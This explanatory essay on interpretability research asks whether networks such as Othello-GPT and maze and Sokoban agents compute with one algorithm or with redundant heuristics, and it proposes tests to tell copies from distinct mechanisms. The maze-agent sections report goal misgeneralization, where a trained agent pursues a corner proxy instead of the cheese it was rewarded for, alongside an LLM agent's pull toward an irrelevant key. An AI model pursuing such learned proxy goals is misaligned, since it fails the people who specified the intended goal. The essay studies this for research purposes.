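A disc can flip many times, so the model needs to work out who owns each square. Researchers can read this from the residual stream with linear formulas called probes, which classify each square as empty, "mine" (owned by the player about to move) or "theirs". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, report an accuracy of 99%. When they changed a disc in the model's internal representation of the board, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position, with almost no errors.

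The model therefore seems to work in two overlapping stages, first reconstructing the board and then finding the legal moves. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) also finds signs that the model compresses the list of moves into a board around its middle layers. In models trained on simpler versions of the game, such as one without flipping, probes could still read the board, but editing it had less of the intended effect. Those models may get some of their answers without using the board.

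The model does not seem to keep a backup of its internal board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the directions their probes used and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three options. The test could miss two copies that always vary together, because the sum of their directions is a single direction. Even models that learn two games with different flipping rules don't keep two separate boards. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) found that they could edit one game's board using probes trained on the other game almost as well as with probes trained on the same game.

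### Evidence for a bag of heuristics

In 2024 Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager published an interim study of how the model carries out the two stages. Their best guess was that the model uses a bag of independent heuristics.

One of their examples from the first stage is a neuron in layer 1 with roughly this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". These four squares are in a row. If B4 and C4 are mine and D4 is theirs, the opponent's discs enclose my two, so they flip and the rule is right. But if D4 is also mine, E4 is empty, and A4 was legal because of some other line, nothing flips in this row. The neuron still marks my discs as "theirs", because its rule doesn't depend on their colour. Later layers correct the mistake. Lin and colleagues often saw the model's estimate for a square move up and down from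 layer to layer, as we would expect if it added up many unreliable rules.

For the second stage, Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that detect *board patterns*. A pattern is an empty square followed by a line of one or more of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. Othello has 1,036 such patterns. They found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns making the same move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 reflects both misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns. Including every neuron with a score above 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6%.

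Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, though it changed the probabilities of other squares by just 0.03%. The effect may be small because the move is also legal along another line or because other neurons detect the same pattern. Ablating a pattern neuron in layer 7 instead raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons lower the scores of legal moves to even out their probabilities.

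Other neurons respond mostly to how many moves the players have made. A corner can't be legal in the first few moves and is much more likely to be legal late in the game, so the move number is a useful but unreliable cue.

Lin and colleagues wrote that the model might have learned a single succinct algorithm in addition to these local rules.

### A short program run in parallel

A commenter on the study replied that even a short algorithm would look like a collection of local rules inside a network. A program for finding legal moves might consist of a few nested loops, but a processor running it carries out a long series of small local checks. If parallel hardware carried out all the checks at once, they would no longer have an order and would look like a mass of unrelated rules. The commenter therefore suggested asking whether a short description generates the whole list of rules.

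This idea comes from complexity theory. A circuit of logic gates accepts inputs of only one size, so adding 8-digit numbers and adding 16-digit numbers require different circuits. A circuit family contains one circuit for every size. If the circuits can differ arbitrarily, a family can solve problems that no program can solve, by having the answers built in. One such problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. A family is *uniform* if a single program can write out the circuit for any size, and that program is then the algorithm behind all the circuits.

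For Othello, the program could be:

- For every square, each of the eight directions, and every number k that fits on the board, add a gate that turns on if the square is empty, the next k squares in that direction are theirs, and the one after that is mine.
- Mark a square as legal if any of its gates is on.

On the usual board this produces 1,036 gates, one for each of the patterns that Lin and colleagues counted. A 6×6 board needs 360 gates, and a 10×10 board needs 2,256. A common procedure produces all the gates, but someone examining them one at a time could easily describe them as 1,036 heuristics, because each gate refers to particular squares and is off in most positions.

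A short generating rule isn't enough by itself, because a short program can also write out a multiplication table, and we would not want to call a memorised table an algorithm for that reason. The size of the list matters too. A table with a separate entry for every possible arrangement of the board would need 3⁶⁴ entries, or about 3 × 10³⁰, whereas the number of pattern gates grows roughly with the cube of the board's width. Othello-GPT handles only one size of board, so its list of gates is finite, and some program can generate any finite list, if only by containing the whole list. For a single network, the criterion therefore has to be that the generating rule is much shorter than the list.

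Whether the network then counts as running the program depends on how much detail the program specifies. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines algorithms so that a program can implement a general algorithm without implementing a more detailed version of it. For example, a program that finds remainders without repeated subtraction implements the modern version of Euclid's algorithm but not the version that subtracts. Similarly, a network could implement "accept a square if any line from it qualifies" without checking the lines one by one.

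### Why the model can't update its board move by move

Another commenter on the study pointed out that a transformer can't follow a game the way people do, by updating the board after each move. Suppose the model finishes its board for move 10 in layer 5. Information only flows from earlier layers to later ones, so when the model processes move 11, layer 6 is the first layer that can use that board. But the board for move 11 should also be finished by layer 5. The model therefore can't have a single module that computes which discs flip, because that module would need its own previous output as an input. With up to 60 moves and only eight layers, the model has to work from partly finished boards. A rough rule like the one for A4 may be a reasonable first estimate under this constraint.

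The commenter also doubted that a rule defined by relative position would be any more efficient, since the model would still have to apply it at every square. An ordinary program can reuse the same instructions for each square, but Othello-GPT has no built-in way to share weights between squares, so it would probably have to learn the check separately for each one. Local rules are therefore quite likely even if a single short algorithm describes what the model does, and finding them is only weak evidence for a bag of heuristics.

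Jim Maar (2025) found a plausible account of how the model uses partly finished boards. Many attention heads seem to copy each square's colour from the partly finished boards the model computed at earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. In one game, the disc on D3 flipped to black at move 16, but the model's partly finished board at move 18 wrongly showed it as white. At the next move, the attention heads corrected the colour, apparently by giving the most weight to the board from move 16. Across 64,000 games, this account correctly predicted the colour that the attention layers wrote for 82% of occupied squares. It describes one method for the whole board, although different heads cover different regions, and Maar considers it only a rough approximation.

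### Later tests of individual rules

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, a tree explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Four questions are too few for many patterns, since a line of three enclosed discs involves five squares, so the other neurons may follow longer rules or no simple rule.

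Singh and colleagues then tested whether neurons were specific to a line. For each playable square, they chose one diagonal pattern and one pattern along a row or column, and ablated the neurons for one of the two. The probability of the move fell by 5.7 percentage points in positions with only the pattern whose neurons they had ablated, and by 3.1 points in positions with only the other pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group of positions and 0.76% of the second. So the neurons are specialised, but the model usually kept some of the move's probability without them, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of other mechanisms they had not found.

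Maar's attempt to find rules for flipping discs was less successful. Maar defined a rule for each combination of direction, number of discs to flip and final square, and assigned neurons to the rules that activated them. One neuron, for example, seemed to handle discs placed on a diagonal that ends at C2. For each move, Maar then kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the others with their average activations. If those neurons did the flipping, the right discs should still have flipped on the model's internal board. This worked no better than replacing every neuron with its average, except in later layers, where many neurons had a matching rule and so stayed intact.

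Maar called this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. But the experiment covered only one set of rules, and Maar had thoroughly checked only one example and could not rule out a bug. If the result is correct, it is also evidence against the simplest version of the single-algorithm view, in which each neuron holds a copy of one exact flipping rule.

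### One rule for many squares, or many rules for one?

Parts of Othello-GPT can substitute for each other only if they bear on the same square. If the detectors for G1 fail, the ones for C5 can't replace them, because they examine different squares. Repeating a check for different squares therefore isn't redundancy, but the model also has several kinds of parts that bear on the same square.

Some of the local rules are the same check applied in different directions. When a move is legal along both a row and a diagonal, losing the row detector may not matter, because Othello requires only one line. Other rules use different information, such as those in neurons that respond to the move number. These are separate heuristics about the same square, and they don't follow from the legality check. Neurons with similar responses can also do different jobs. Singh and colleagues found that, of the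 four neurons whose decision trees best matched "G2 has just flipped", two marked G2 as "theirs" and the other two did something else.

In the second stage, the data mostly show one rule repeated across squares and directions, with some other cues added. The neurons' coverage may be higher than the reported percentages. Of the 1,036 patterns, 76 can't occur because they start from the four central squares, which are never empty. If Lin and colleagues calculated their percentages from all 1,036, their neurons covered about 81% of the possible patterns by the strict standard and 98% by the looser one.

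The first stage is less clear. Copying colours from earlier moves seems to be a common method, but the rule for A4 only approximates flipping. A few such rules can't show whether the model has the same approximation for other edge squares or a different one for each.

### Comparing the rule with the list

One could test this by comparing the length of the full list of patterns with the length of a program that generates it. The 1,036 patterns, written out separately, contain 4,648 conditions, such as "B4 is theirs". Each condition takes about 8 bits: 6 to name one of 64 squares and 2 for its state. The full list therefore takes about 37,000 bits. The program might take 250 characters, or 2,000 bits.

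The rules inside the model will not match the program exactly, so a fair comparison has to include corrections:

length of the program + length of the corrections < length of the full list.

Replacing one pattern would take about 46 bits, 36 for the new pattern and 10 to identify the one it replaces. With 100 corrections, the total is about 6,600 bits, still far below 37,000. With about 770, the program no longer saves any bits. This comparison is a version of the *minimum description length* principle, under which the best model minimises its own length plus the length of the data encoded with it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains the principle but notes that it is unclear how to measure the length of the function that a neural network computes. The result would depend on how researchers translate neurons into rules and on the language they write the rules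 in.

Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for how the model stores its board. A separate probe for each combination of the 64 squares and three states requires 98,304 numbers in total. They replaced these probes with one code for squares, one for states and a shared way of combining the two. This version used 56,582 numbers and read the board with 99% accuracy, while a generic compression method of about the same size reached 85%. They do not claim that the model itself uses these codes.

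The comparison for the rules that compute the board and the legal moves would have to use what happens inside the model, because the rules of Othello describe the moves of any model that plays legally. Accurate pattern detectors would also compress well just because the game is regular, so mistakes in the rules would be more informative. If a single algorithm generates the rough rules, the rule for A4 should have counterparts at A5 and on the other edges, and these should also disregard the colour of the discs. Researchers could write a generating rule from half of the squares and use it to predict the neurons for the other half, including when they go wrong. If each square had its own kind of mistake, the corrections to the generating rule would soon take up as much space as the list of rules.

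## Redundant goal signals in a maze-solving agent

Othello-GPT only predicts legal moves, so its heuristics are about the rules of the game. A network that acts to reach something might instead have a collection of goals. The best-known example is a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever computations lead to a reward, and rewarded it when the mouse reached the cheese.

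In one version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Most later work uses a version in which the cheese could be anywhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner and occasionally to neither.

Whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner is partly predictable. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, collected about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time from three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the other two were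 the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured in steps and in a straight line. The shorter each distance was, the more likely the agent was to go for the cheese.

The third distance is surprising because an agent that only minimized the length of its route would be unaffected by it. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence is modest, since the model is still right 81.7% of the time without that distance.

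### Eleven channels for one piece of cheese

The network has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture of the maze. Each filter produces a *channel*, a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each position. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found eleven whose high values followed the cheese when they moved it.

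They then ran an interchange intervention, copying these eleven channels from one maze into another. The agent's most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the first maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location, though they also carry some other information.

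When the researchers set a single value in channel 55 to 5.5, at a position they chose, the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze, sometimes ignoring the real cheese.

To compare edits, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that led directly there. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one value in each of the eleven channels to 1. The difference compounds with each step. On a ten-step path, the chance of following the direct route exactly is 1.3% at 0.647 and 2.6% at 0.695.

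Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network's goal representations are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable".

They could also weaken the agent's attraction to the cheese and strengthen its attraction to the corner. They computed a *cheese vector* by subtracting the network's activations without cheese in the maze from its activations with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations as the agent moved made it much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding a similar *top-right vector* drew the agent to the corner. Making both changes at once produced both effects.

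### Shard theory

Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, had earlier developed shard theory with Quintin Pope. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, describes human values as *shards*, or influences on decisions. Rewards build up shards, and particular contexts activate them. For example, if a friend's smile is rewarding, it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

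*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same idea to artificial agents. A baby who gets a lollipop into its mouth by chance becomes more likely to reach for bright red discs. Reaching is useful only when a red disc is in view, but it can combine with other responses, such as crying until somebody brings the lollipop closer. Training should therefore produce many drives that each helped to earn rewards in some situations, rather than a single drive to obtain reward. An interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP contrasts "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

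Members of the maze team considered their results strong evidence for the theory. An agent that always went to the cheese would have earned every reward in training, whereas one that went to the corner and stopped would have missed many of them. The trained agent was nevertheless drawn to both the cheese and the corner, and the situation affected where it went. The team also thought that cheese-seeking consisted of smaller "subshards". Editing channel 88 redirected the agent much as editing channel 55 did, but editing channel 42 seemed to work only in certain parts of the maze.

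### Eleven copies of one location

A reader of the team's early results asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation, when it might only record where the cheese is. A team member replied that any motivation must be made of parts that are not themselves motivations, and that the agent's pursuit changes when you change where it "thinks" the cheese is. This reply is reasonable, but it also means that eleven records of the cheese's location need not be eleven motivations.

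The competing reading is that the channels are copies of one variable, which feeds a single route-finding process, while the pull towards the corner is a separate influence. A simple model of this adds up the eleven channels at every square and takes the square with the highest total as the target. Each possible move then gets the score

u × (progress towards the target) + v × (progress towards the corner),

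where u and v are the strengths of the two attractions, and u is larger when the cheese is near.

Nobody has found this formula in the network, but it would explain most of the results. Subtracting the cheese vector would remove the target but leave the attraction to the corner, and because the two attractions are separate terms, a researcher could change both at once. Redundancy would keep the target in place if one channel were lost, but one very large value could still move it because the formula adds the channels together. Under a majority vote, which the Space Shuttle's computers used, the ten channels that still marked the real cheese would have overruled the edited one.

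The channels are probably not perfect copies of each other. Editing several channels worked better than editing one, even when the single edit was larger, which we would not expect if later layers simply added the channels together. If channel 42 matters only in some places, later layers must also use it differently from channel 55. Some of the eleven could be copies, while others belong to more specialised mechanisms that also steer the agent to the cheese.

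### Counting copies and counting goals

How many copies of a goal signal an agent has is a separate question from how many goals it has. Similarly, a person can note one dental appointment in a diary, on a phone and on the fridge, or write several appointments in a single diary, even two for the same time.

The model above has eleven redundant channels and two attractions, one to the cheese and one to the corner. Deleting ten of the channels would remove the redundancy, but the agent would still have both attractions. Setting v to zero would leave the agent with one goal but all eleven channels. The eleven channels are therefore no evidence that the maze agent has several goals. The evidence for that comes from its choices at decision squares and from the separate effects of the two vectors.

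Counting goals is also harder than counting channels. *Shard Theory* treats shards as the form a utility function takes in an agent with limited computing power, where each shard represents one term. An agent that always chose the move with the highest score in the model would maximise one function with two terms, and one could reasonably describe it as having one goal or two.

Later experiments show that several learned attractions can combine into a fairly consistent ranking. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses in small mazes, then trained 96 of them further with a second goal object. Each agent then had to choose between the objects in all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24, which included colours and shapes not seen in training.

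Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing one over another depended only on the difference between their scores. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the others, although nothing in training required the choices to be consistent. The agent's attractions from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

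These agents therefore had both something like one utility function and several attractions with different histories. The result doesn't show how the networks produced the ranking, because separate drives whose strengths add up could produce the same scores.

It can also be unclear whether an attraction is a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a marked square in a grid that also contained a useless key. The model nearly always reached the square, but picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The attraction to the key could be a second goal or just a learned association between keys and progress. Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

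### Is there a common planner?

The dispute about agents depends more on whether the network uses one process to find routes to all targets or separate reflexes for each. The edits to channel 55 are some evidence for a general process. The agent could follow corridors to places where cheese had never appeared in training, so something in the network must combine the false cheese location with the actual walls. But redirection often failed, and nobody has traced how the network gets from the eleven channels to a move.

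Researchers know less about the agent's attraction to the top-right corner. Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent less likely to go there, so the vector does not isolate the cause. If researchers could find a signal for the corner's location and move it, they could test whether the agent finds its way to the new position, as it does when they edit channel 55.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels indicate a direction. Channel 121, for example, means roughly "go up". When the cheese was in the region used in training, high values in this channel almost always pointed to the cheese, but when the cheese was elsewhere, they often pointed to the corner. In 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting the channel to zero raised the agent's rate of finding the cheese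 from 40% to 52%.

The cheese and the corner therefore affect movement through some of the same channels. This would happen if a shared planner sometimes received the wrong target, or if two separate mechanisms ended in the same "go up" signal. The study's hypothesis is that many components each push for a move and the last layers add up the pushes. Another guess in the study is that the agent first learned to go to the corner and then to the cheese, and that training ended before the older goal had disappeared. Brown and Young's results make this second guess more plausible, although their agents learned the two goals in separate stages.

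Redundant signals and a common planner also exist together in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that this agent has 20 channels for the future movements of boxes, with three to six for each direction. The channels for one direction are not simply copies, because some hold moves that are about to happen and others hold moves for later.

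The network builds its plan in these channels. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another path can replace them. If two good paths remain, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both paths stayed active. They found the main parts of the planning mechanism in four other trained networks too.

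This makes a shared planner in the maze agent more plausible, but the maze network has no memory and processes each picture once. The Sokoban network keeps a memory between moves and runs its three layers three times before each move, so it can extend a plan gradually.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* found something closer to separate reflexes in an agent that plays Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft. Its author trained copies of the agent further on single goals, such as killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of about 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new goal. Sets of weights for two goals also mostly worked together. The author failed to find a representation of the agent's current goal, which might have made it possible to redirect the agent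 to any goal.

The author compares the result to shards that activate under certain conditions. But the transplanted weights came from extra training on the new goals, so transplanting them mainly shows how little has to change to strengthen a goal. The original agent could still have used a common planner that the search missed, and the new weights may have changed only how much it valued each target.

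## Observations that separate copies from distinct heuristics

In several of these cases, researchers showed that parts of a network overlapped but not whether they worked in the same way. Their experiments and the engineering records suggest six tests that could help tell copies from distinct heuristics. For each one, the table lists the result expected in an ideal case for each kind of overlap, and who has run the test.

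| Test | Replicated copies | Coded parts | Counterweights | Distinct heuristics | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare mistakes on unusual inputs | Wrong on the same inputs | No part gives a full answer alone | No answers of their own to compare | Wrong on different inputs, except where the input is hard for both | Knight and Leveson, on programs; only a proposal for parts of one network |
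| Add separate noise to each part | Fail at different times, but equally often on any given input | Combined answer survives small errors | Noise in one part causes an opposite response in the other | Fail at different rates on the same input | Only a proposal |
| Swap internal values | One part's value can replace another's | Only a complete set of values can replace another set | A new value in one part changes how strongly the other opposes it | Only the final answers are interchangeable | Several teams, between inputs; mostly a proposal between parts |
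| Transfer a part to another condition | Helps in every condition | Helps in every condition if enough other parts are present | Opposes its partner in every condition | Helps only where its cue works | Bayat Makou and colleagues, on Pythia models |
| Graded ablation of one part | Other parts do not respond | Other parts do not respond, and the combined answer holds until the error is too large | The other part responds steadily in the opposite direction | Other parts do not respond | Ahmad and colleagues, on five language models |
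| Search for a short generating rule | One rule, repeated | One rule with different settings | A rule that refers to the other part | Hardly shorter than the list of parts | Partly run on modular addition; only a proposal for Othello-GPT |

Graded ablation can identify counterweights, but it can't separate copies from distinct heuristics, because neither has to respond when a neighbouring part changes. A copy in a later layer may still respond, as some backup heads in GPT-2 Small seem to, so a response doesn't rule out copies.

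### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose a network has two pathways for the same task, and a researcher tests each one with the other removed. On 1,000 unusual inputs, each pathway gets 100 wrong. If the errors are independent, both pathways should be wrong on about 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 inputs. If the pathways are exact copies, they should be wrong on the same 100.

A count near 10 or near 100 would be fairly easy to interpret, but a count of 40 would be harder. It would be far too high for chance alone, since independent errors would rarely coincide more than 20 times, and that still leaves at least three explanations.

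- The pathways use different methods, and some inputs are hard for both. If 250 of the inputs are hard, each pathway gets 40% of those wrong, and neither makes any mistakes on the rest, then both are wrong on 250 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 40.
- The pathways use different methods but share an early step. If that step fails on 36 inputs, and each pathway makes another 64 mistakes of its own, about 4 of those will coincide by chance, which again gives 40.
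- The pathways are imperfect copies. Training could give them slightly different weights, so that on 250 borderline inputs each one falls on the wrong side 40% of the time, more or less independently of the other.

Controlling for difficulty helps test the second explanation. The researcher groups the inputs by a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the two pathways, such as the number of carries in a sum, and compares the errors within each group. If difficulty explains the 40 coincidences, the 250 hard inputs contain 100 errors from each pathway. Independence then predicts 40 coincidences in that group, matching the observed number. If a shared step is responsible and it fails equally often on easy and hard inputs, the 250 hard inputs contain about 25 errors from each pathway. Independence then predicts about 2.5 coincidences in that group, but the researcher would find about 10.

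A crude measure of difficulty leaves some inputs harder than others within each group, so pathways with different methods will still fail together more often than expected, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. A researcher can also control for too much. If the researcher estimates difficulty from the errors of other networks, and those networks learned the same procedure as the two pathways, every input on which that procedure fails will count as hard. The excess of joint failures would then disappear even though the pathways share a method.

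Copies would also give the same wrong answer much more often than pathways that err independently. If each question has nine equally likely wrong answers, independent pathways would give the same one in only about 4 of the 40 cases. But some wrong answers are likely with almost any method, such as one that is 10 too low because of a forgotten carry, so this comparison needs a similar adjustment.

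None of this separates the first explanation from the third, because neither produces an excess once difficulty is controlled for. The researcher might be able to separate them by adding random noise to each pathway many times on the same input and recording how often it fails. Two copies should fail at similar rates on every input, whereas two heuristics could fail at quite different rates on individual inputs even if their averages match. A pathway with a larger output may tolerate more noise, so the researcher would first have to adjust the noise until the pathways' average failure rates matched.

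Both experiments need pathways that still work alone and make enough mistakes to count, which is why the inputs have to be unusual.

### Redundancy and degeneracy in biology

Edelman and Gally (2001) describe biology's distinction between *redundancy* (identical elements with the same function) and *degeneracy* (different elements with the same function). Identical elements succeed and fail together in every situation, while degenerate ones match in some situations and diverge in others. An organism with degenerate elements may therefore cope with a change that would make all the duplicates fail.

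Distinct heuristics are degenerate in this sense, but so are different complete algorithms, such as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Evidence of degeneracy therefore rules out copies but does not show that a network is a bag of heuristics.

*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* argues that demonstrating degeneracy requires changing the conditions, and illustrates this with neurons that control a crab's stomach. Experimenters can start the chewing rhythm by stimulating a particular neuron or by applying a peptide, and the two rhythms are comparable. When Powell and colleagues (2021) added a hormone, the rhythms diverged, even though the hormone acted on the same electrical current in the same neuron in both cases, so different mechanisms must have been producing them. A signal from a sensory nerve, however, affected both rhythms in much the same way.

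An investigator who tried only the sensory signal could have concluded that the two mechanisms were identical. Comparing mistakes on unusual inputs carries the same risk, because two heuristics diverge only if the inputs disturb something on which they differ. For instance, an expensive bottle of wine misleads both friends estimating the restaurant bill, but a table that orders only starters would show that their methods differ.

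Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) proposed ways to measure both properties. They used mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. To measure a group's influence on the output, and not just its correlation with it, the experimenter injects random noise into the group and calculates how much information the output then carries about the group's state. Let I(k) be the average result for groups of k parts, out of n parts in total. Then

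redundancy = n × I(1) − I(n)

degeneracy = Σₖ [I(k) − (k/n) × I(n)].

Redundancy is high when the parts' separate contributions add up to more than their joint contribution. Degeneracy is high when small groups of parts have more than their proportional share of influence. Parts that all influence the output in the same way are meant to score high on redundancy and low on degeneracy, while parts that overlap but also have effects of their own are meant to score high on both.

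These numbers depend on how the rest of the system combines the parts. Take three copies that each output 0 or 1, hold them at 0, and inject noise by replacing an output with a coin toss.

| How the system combines three copies | I(1) | I(2) | I(3) | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds their outputs | 1 | 1.5 | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| Takes a majority vote | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | −1 | −0.19 |

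Triple modular redundancy therefore gets a negative redundancy score. One copy can't change a vote while the other two agree, so each copy appears to have no influence alone. According to the paper on motor control, the formula gives redundancy minus *synergy*, which is information available only from several parts together. A score of zero can mean that the two cancel out.

A more basic limitation is that injecting noise overwrites whatever the part was computing, so the measures describe how the part influences the output but not how it computed its own value. Three different heuristics whose outputs the network adds together would score 1.19 and 0.69, the same as three copies. The paper states that, under its definition, it makes no difference whether the elements themselves are identical.

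The measures can detect parts that overlap on one output but have separate effects on another, provided the experimenter includes both outputs. In a simulated elbow that the paper discusses, removing feedback from the tendons left the arm able to move smoothly but abolished the usual three-burst pattern of muscle activity. Tendon feedback is therefore dispensable for the movement but necessary for the muscle pattern. Attention heads that overlap on one narrow task could likewise have separate effects on another.

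*Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* applies the 1999 measure to small networks of on–off units. Large networks are harder to measure because the number of possible groups of units doubles with each added unit. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that the full version of a related calculation is intractable for a language model, so researchers measure pairs of attention heads instead.

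Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded the size of each head's output while models wrote 100-token answers. Heads in early and late layers mostly carried overlapping (redundant) information, while heads in middle layers carried more information that was available only from heads taken together (synergistic). This pattern was absent before training. Adding noise to the weights of the most redundant heads reduced the models' accuracy on maths problems less than adding it to the weights of the most synergistic heads.

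That fits the idea that redundant heads have substitutes, but the researchers measured overall accuracy and did not check which heads failed together. Comparing heads by the size of their outputs also ignores the direction of those outputs. In GPT-2 Small, a name mover and a negative name mover might both produce large outputs whenever the next word should be a name. They would then appear redundant, even though one raises the name's score and the other lowers it.

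Pairwise comparisons can also miss how a larger group is organised. *Shannon observables* (2025) gives the example of a layer in which several subgroups of neurons each encode a different aspect of the answer, with many duplicates inside each subgroup. Two neurons from different subgroups would seem to carry unique information, even though the layer could lose either one without losing any information. The problem is worse in Hamming's code, where any two or three positions are independent of each other.

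### Ablating several parts together

A simpler approach is to ablate two or three parts together and compare the damage with the sum of the damage from ablating each part alone. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) did this with Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov used a second network to break Geneformer's residual stream into features, many of which correspond to a biological process such as cell division. Kendiukhov then ablated every combination of features within each of eight sets of three, and measured the change in features near the end of the network.

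If d is the size of the change, the ratio for three features is

|d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|).

Kendiukhov compared the joint effect of several features with the sum of their individual effects. The ratio of the two is 1 if the effects add up. For features from the same biological process, it averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of about 5,000 measurements and larger in seven. Kendiukhov concluded that the features carry redundant copies of the same information.

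Copies could produce these ratios, but so could different cues that affect the same later feature. Once removing two cues has reduced that feature to zero, removing a third can't lower it further, even if the third cue worked differently. Successive steps of one process could also produce these ratios, since each set took its features from layers 0, 5 and 11. If the first feature works entirely by activating the second, removing both does no more than removing one, and the ratio for the pair is 0.5. Neither feature would be a backup for the other, since the process needs both.

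One of the eight sets combined features for DNA repair with features for cell division. Features for two processes should overlap less than features for one, but this set's ratio was 0.56, slightly lower than the average for the others. This is weak evidence because there was only one such set, but it suggests that the ratio doesn't measure copies of information about a particular process.

The unit of measurement could also explain much of the result. The d in the formula is Cohen's d, an average change divided by its spread, which can be the spread of the activations or of the changes themselves. If it is the spread of the changes, features with equal effects that vary independently from cell to cell would give a ratio below 1 even if their average effects added up perfectly. Two such features double the average change but raise its spread by a factor of √2, so the ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71.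 For three features it is 1/√3, or 0.58. These are close to the reported ratios of 0.74 and 0.59. If Kendiukhov calculated the spread this way, the ratios are not even good evidence of overlap.

Spare parts in the ordinary sense would give a ratio above 1, because if either of two parts is enough, removing one does no damage and only removing both does. For the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 Small, the ratio was 1.9. People describe both networks as redundant, but their ratios are on opposite sides of 1. A ratio different from 1 usually shows that parts interact or share an effect. Finding out whether they are copies requires examining what each one computes.

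### Swapping values and changing conditions

Interchange interventions give a closer view of the computation. They are most informative when the copied value is an intermediate quantity, such as the total of 14 when Llama answers questions about months, rather than the final answer. But most of these interventions compare the same place in the network on two different inputs.

To test whether two parts are copies, a researcher would have to replace one part's value with the other's on the same input. The closest existing experiment gave GPT-2 Small's backup heads the name movers' input. A failed swap would be hard to interpret, though, because two copies could store the same quantity in different directions. The researcher could first learn a translation between those directions, but a flexible enough translation can make unrelated parts appear to match.

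Comparing the geometry of two representations (which inputs each represents similarly) doesn't establish whether they are copies or distinct heuristics. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains how networks that compute the same function can have different geometries, and cites earlier work on networks that have identical geometry but compute different functions.

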